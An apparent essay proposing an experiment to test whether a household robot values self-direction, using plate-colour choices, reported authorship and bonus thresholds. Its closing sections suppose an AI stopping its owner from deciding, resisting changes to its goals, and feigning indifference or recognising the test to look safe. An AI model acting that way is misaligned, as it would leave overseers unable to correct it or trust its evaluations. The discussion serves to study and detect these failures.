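Suppose a designer claims to have built a household robot that has a sense of authorship but no wish for self-direction. One way to check would be to have the robot do the same task with the same result, sometimes by choice and sometimes under orders.

The robot sets the table with blue or white plates, and nobody cares which. In 100 rounds, it chooses the colour. In another 100, a person tells it which colour to use, giving the same colours in a different order. In a few extra rounds, a person sets the table instead. After each round, the robot reports who set the table and who chose the plates. It then repeatedly decides whether to choose the colour itself in the next round or have a person choose it.

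A robot with authorship alone should report that it set the table in both of the main conditions but chose the plates in only one of them. It should not prefer either condition. Other results would point to different conclusions:

| Reports of who decided | Preference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None | Authorship without a wish for self-direction |
| Correct | Chosen rounds, even at a cost | Authorship with a wish for self-direction |
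| Unreliable | None | The robot may be indifferent only because it can't tell the difference |
| Unreliable | Chosen rounds | Something else about these rounds attracts it |

An even split would be weak evidence of indifference. Over 200 decisions, a robot that picked at random would usually select the chosen rounds between 43% and 57% of the time, so a slight preference could go unnoticed. A better method, as with the joystick player, is to raise the reward for the ordered rounds gradually until the robot switches to them. A robot with no wish for self-direction should switch for a one-cent bonus, while one that values self-direction at three cents should need a bonus of more than three.

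The two kinds of round must also be equally predictable. *Autonomy in learning* (Zhang, van Lieshout and Bekkering, 2026) raises the possibility that people are motivated by being able to predict the result of a choice, not by the choice itself. The person should therefore give each order early enough for the robot to know what is coming.

Correct reports don't prove that the robot has a useful sense of authorship, because it could read them from a log of its commands. To check, the experimenters could arrange for some plates to break because of the robot's grip and others because a visitor bumps into the table. The robot should change its grip only when its grip broke the plate, and it should do so even when it was following orders.

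### What the test would miss

The robot could pass the test and still want control as a means to something else. The test makes the results equal, which removes any practical reason to prefer one's own decisions, but in ordinary life the results often differ. Suppose the robot wants to keep the carpet clean, and on that measure its own plan for a party scores 10, while its owner's plan, which involves a lot of red wine, scores 6. The robot then has a reason to stop its owner from deciding, because its own plan scores 4 points more, even if it has no wish for self-direction.

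Byrnes expects an AI without approval reward to protect its goals in much the same way. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to make sure it keeps wanting to, since otherwise it may stop before finding a cure. The robot could be completely indifferent to who chooses the plates and still resist an attempt to change its goals. The designer would need a separate test to detect this, in which the owner's orders conflict with the robot's goals.

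A robot with such a goal might also pretend to be indifferent so people trust it with more important decisions. A language model might say it doesn't mind being directed because its training rewarded that answer. Offering a bonus makes words alone less useful, but a system that recognises the test can still choose whatever makes it look safe.

The stakes also matter. People who happily follow a guide round a museum, or let someone else choose the plates for one evening, would usually refuse to let that person make every decision from then on, with no way to take back control. The designer would therefore have to vary how much the robot hands over and for how long, and repeat the test after the robot has spent months making its own decisions.
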